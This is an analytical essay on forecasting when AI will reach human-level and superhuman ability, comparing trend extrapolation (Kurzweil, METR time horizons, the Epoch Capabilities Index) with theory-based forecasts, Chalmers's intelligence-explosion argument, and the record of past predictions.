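Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technology improves exponentially, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In a talk for the website Edge in the early 2000s, he claimed that the pace of progress was doubling every decade. He counted the microchip as the fifth technology in the same exponential trend in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers couldn't shrink the tubes any further, and he expected another technology to replace flat chips too.

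To turn this trend into a date, he needed to know how much computing a brain does. His estimate amounts to about 200 calculations a second at each connection:

100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second = 20 million billion calculations per second

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years. In 2022 Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card cost about $1,600. At that price, $1,000 bought less than a tenth of what he had forecast, even counting the card's least precise operations.

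Kurzweil expected researchers to supply the software by modelling every region of the brain within thirty years. His date of 2029 for human-level machines therefore depends on a theory of the brain as well as a trend. His date of 2045 for the Singularity depends more on hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that by then $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, about as many as he attributed to all human brains together, and that a trillion dollars a year would buy a billion times more. This is a forecast of computation, and it supports a forecast of intelligence only if programs use that computation well.

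*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his law. Readers added counterexamples, such as the speed record for manned aircraft, which dates from 1976. One defender replied that many technologies do improve by a fairly steady percentage each year for long periods. He may be right, but a forecaster still has to know which technologies will keep improving at that rate.

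### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most influential trend of recent years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Researchers run the model on over a hundred software tasks. It usually completes the short ones and fails at the long ones, so they fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

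*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

By spring 2026 those tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To find where a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it fails, and they had few left. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that even the 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The human completion times were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

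*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR published in November. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on The Information. Most of the human completion times are still estimates.

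Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. That would take about seven doublings from 16 hours (16 × 2^7 = 2,048), or 5.6 from a 40-hour week.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 40 months |

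Counting from November 2026, the newest figures give a date in mid-2028, while the older seven-month trend gives early 2030. The date also depends on the starting point. Using the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of the bottom would remove 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at four months each.

### What a year-long horizon would mean

A machine with a 2,000-hour horizon would have an even chance of finishing a well-specified software project that takes a skilled person a year. Someone who needs a higher success rate would have to wait longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours for 80% success, two doublings short of its 16-hour horizon for 50%.

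The tasks are also easier than most jobs in some ways. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that a computer can score every task in the original set, that the model never has to deal with other agents, and that its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. His objection has some merit, since multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand takes most people a long time, but a computer does it instantly.

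Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Using these data and similar figures from Google, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

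If that gap stayed constant, it would only push back the forecast date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would grow too. But the comparison is rough, because researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Some of METR's new tasks also call for judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the evaluations good enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

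Even a machine that did every year-long task well would have matched skilled workers without surpassing the best of them. A company could run thousands of copies at high speed, and together they might well achieve things that no human team could, but we can't infer this from the horizon alone.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, choosing the values that best fit the published results. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Epoch can therefore compare AI models that never took the same tests and keep tracking the trend when an old test becomes too easy.

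GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to what METR measures directly. Both trends, however, depend heavily on tests whose answers a computer can check.

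The index relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. The writer Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He thought intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different animals and machines combine in different amounts. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do. On his view, intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could surpass us.

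Kelly's argument does not rule out superintelligence. A machine that beat the best people at every kind of thinking would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, without anyone having to add the abilities together. But the argument is a problem for anyone who forecasts superintelligence from an index. The index can keep rising because models improve at mathematics and coding, while their judgement about research improves much more slowly. One ability that lags far behind could postpone superintelligence for years without showing up in the average.

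### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Surveys avoid the choice of a trend by asking people to weigh all the evidence, which assumes that experts on AI are also good at forecasting it. A 2023 survey gives reason to doubt this. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the wording alone moved the date by 69 years.

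The forecasts below are from 2026. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly a system so capable that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
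| Zvi Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | General intelligence | Median of about three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring | General intelligence | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring | General intelligence | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

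The first entry comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the second from Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, and the third from the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its survey also came before METR's November findings about Anthropic, which sharply changed several forecasts. Eli Lifland, an AI Futures forecaster, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027.

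### Steam engines before thermodynamics

People can measure a trend long before they can explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall had monthly figures for how much water their engines lifted per bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled over the next thirty years. An owner could have used those figures to estimate his next coal bill without knowing any thermodynamics.

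But he could not have extended the line forever. Carnot's work eventually led to a formula for the limit, with temperatures measured in kelvin:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

If the boiler is at 150 degrees Celsius (423 kelvin) and the condenser at 40 degrees (313 kelvin), the most efficient engine possible turns 26% of the heat into work. The best Cornish engines converted about a tenth. Two more doublings in efficiency would have exceeded this limit, but the mine owners could not have seen that from their figures.

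We have no formula for the limit of intelligence like Carnot's for the efficiency of heat engines. Human intelligence is probably not the limit, as Kurzweil argued, but the method used to build AI may have a lower limit of its own. Engineers got past the limit of the Cornish engine by using hotter steam. If training stalls, AI developers may also find a way to continue, but we can't predict from an old trend how long that will take.

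Forecasts about microchips had a similar problem. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's law, the trend in the number of components on a chip, which lasted for more than fifty years. Moore halved his predicted growth rate in 1975. The number of components kept rising, but clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because chips were getting too hot. Both trends had looked equally reliable, and engineers had to understand transistors to see why only one would continue.

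A small theory can sometimes help a forecaster. *METR Time Horizons* puts the fast trend at tenfold growth a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, and attributes it to the growing share of computing power that developers spend on reinforcement learning. That share can't grow forever, so the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure matches the fast rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

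The comparison with steam fails in one respect. Everybody could agree on what it meant to lift a ton of water by a foot, but a time horizon depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and a different set might give a different trend.

### Do gains feed further gains?

If AI systems help to build better ones, progress may speed up, and any straight extrapolation will give dates that are too late. Chalmers set out this argument in 2010 with three premises:

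- The equivalence premise: people will build AI at the human level.
- The extension premise: they will then build AI that exceeds the most intelligent human.
- The amplification premise: such an AI will lead to one that exceeds us by as much as we exceed mice.

Chalmers defended the extension premise by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can improve. Engineers can change a program or a training procedure, whereas parents, who also create human-level intelligence, can't make their next child cleverer by refining their technique. For the amplification premise, he relied on the idea that a more intelligent machine is correspondingly better at designing intelligent machines.

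The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have calculated, for instance, that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. He also expected bottlenecks, because a faster researcher may still have to wait for a slow experiment.

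The disagreement depends on how long each doubling of AI capability takes compared with the one before, which nobody knows. Suppose the next doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and no number of doublings takes more than five. If each takes 110% as long, the first ten take nearly 16 years. As with the complexity brake, growing difficulty need not slow progress if research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and AI systems might expand that effort much faster than universities can.

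METR has tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and their report came out in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's own capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

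Outsiders can't check that guess properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause of the acceleration. But Naam cites two economists who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fitted the same data points quite well with a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

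If METR is right, gains in AI are already feeding further gains, which is important evidence for part of Chalmers's argument. But it doesn't show whether the next doubling will take 80% or 110% as long as the last one, which anyone predicting an intelligence explosion would need to know.

### How past forecasts did

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Their theory of mind was that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, and they believed their programs already captured it. Hofstadter's theory led him to the opposite mistake of underestimating machines. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicted a computer's chess victory from the steady rise in programs' ratings.

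| Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion by 1968 | Theory | Almost thirty years early |
| Simon, 1965: machines do any human work by 1985 | Theory | Wrong |
| Hofstadter, 1979: champion chess needs general intelligence | Theory | Wrong in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computers beat the best chess players by 2000 | Trend | Right |
| Kurzweil, early 2000s: life expectancy soon rises by over a year every year | Trend | Wrong |
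| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year | Trend | Probably too low |

Kurzweil assumed that annual gains in life expectancy would accelerate from about a hundred days as biology became a branch of computing. In the decade after his forecast, life expectancy in the United States rose by only about two years.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI's time horizon would be below 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and in November the reported horizon was about a working week. The comparison is approximate because the tasks had changed. Others underestimated progress by more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this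 year.

In this small sample, forecasts based on trends did better than those based on theories, mainly when the forecaster predicted what she had measured and did not look very far ahead. The forecasts based on theories were more ambitious, so they had more chances to be wrong. A mistaken theory of intelligence may still be worse for forecasting than no theory, because Simon's forecast was too early, Hofstadter's was too late, and neither man could tell from his theory which way he was likely to err.

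The scenario in *AI 2027* is harder to score. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both may be right, because they compare the scenario with different measures of AI progress.

### When, how far and what kind of mind

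Extrapolating a trend can reasonably predict when something will happen if people already measure it and the date is only a year or two away. For a larger milestone, the forecaster also has to decide what value of the trend would count as reaching it. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they don't know what time horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers' work.

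That choice can matter as much as the data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brings the milestone forward by about six months with no change in the trend. His judgement about what programmers' work requires is a small piece of a theory of intelligence.

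No trend can show how far beyond human ability machines will go, because the same early figures fit both a curve that levels off just above human ability and one that continues far past it. Superintelligence is outside the range of anything METR and Epoch have measured. A forecaster can still say that machines are quickly approaching the human level on many tasks, and that she knows of no reason for them to stop there.

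We can learn even less from trends about what kind of mind to expect. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve its models. The time horizon combines such strengths and weaknesses into one figure. To predict them, a forecaster would need to know something about how the machine works.
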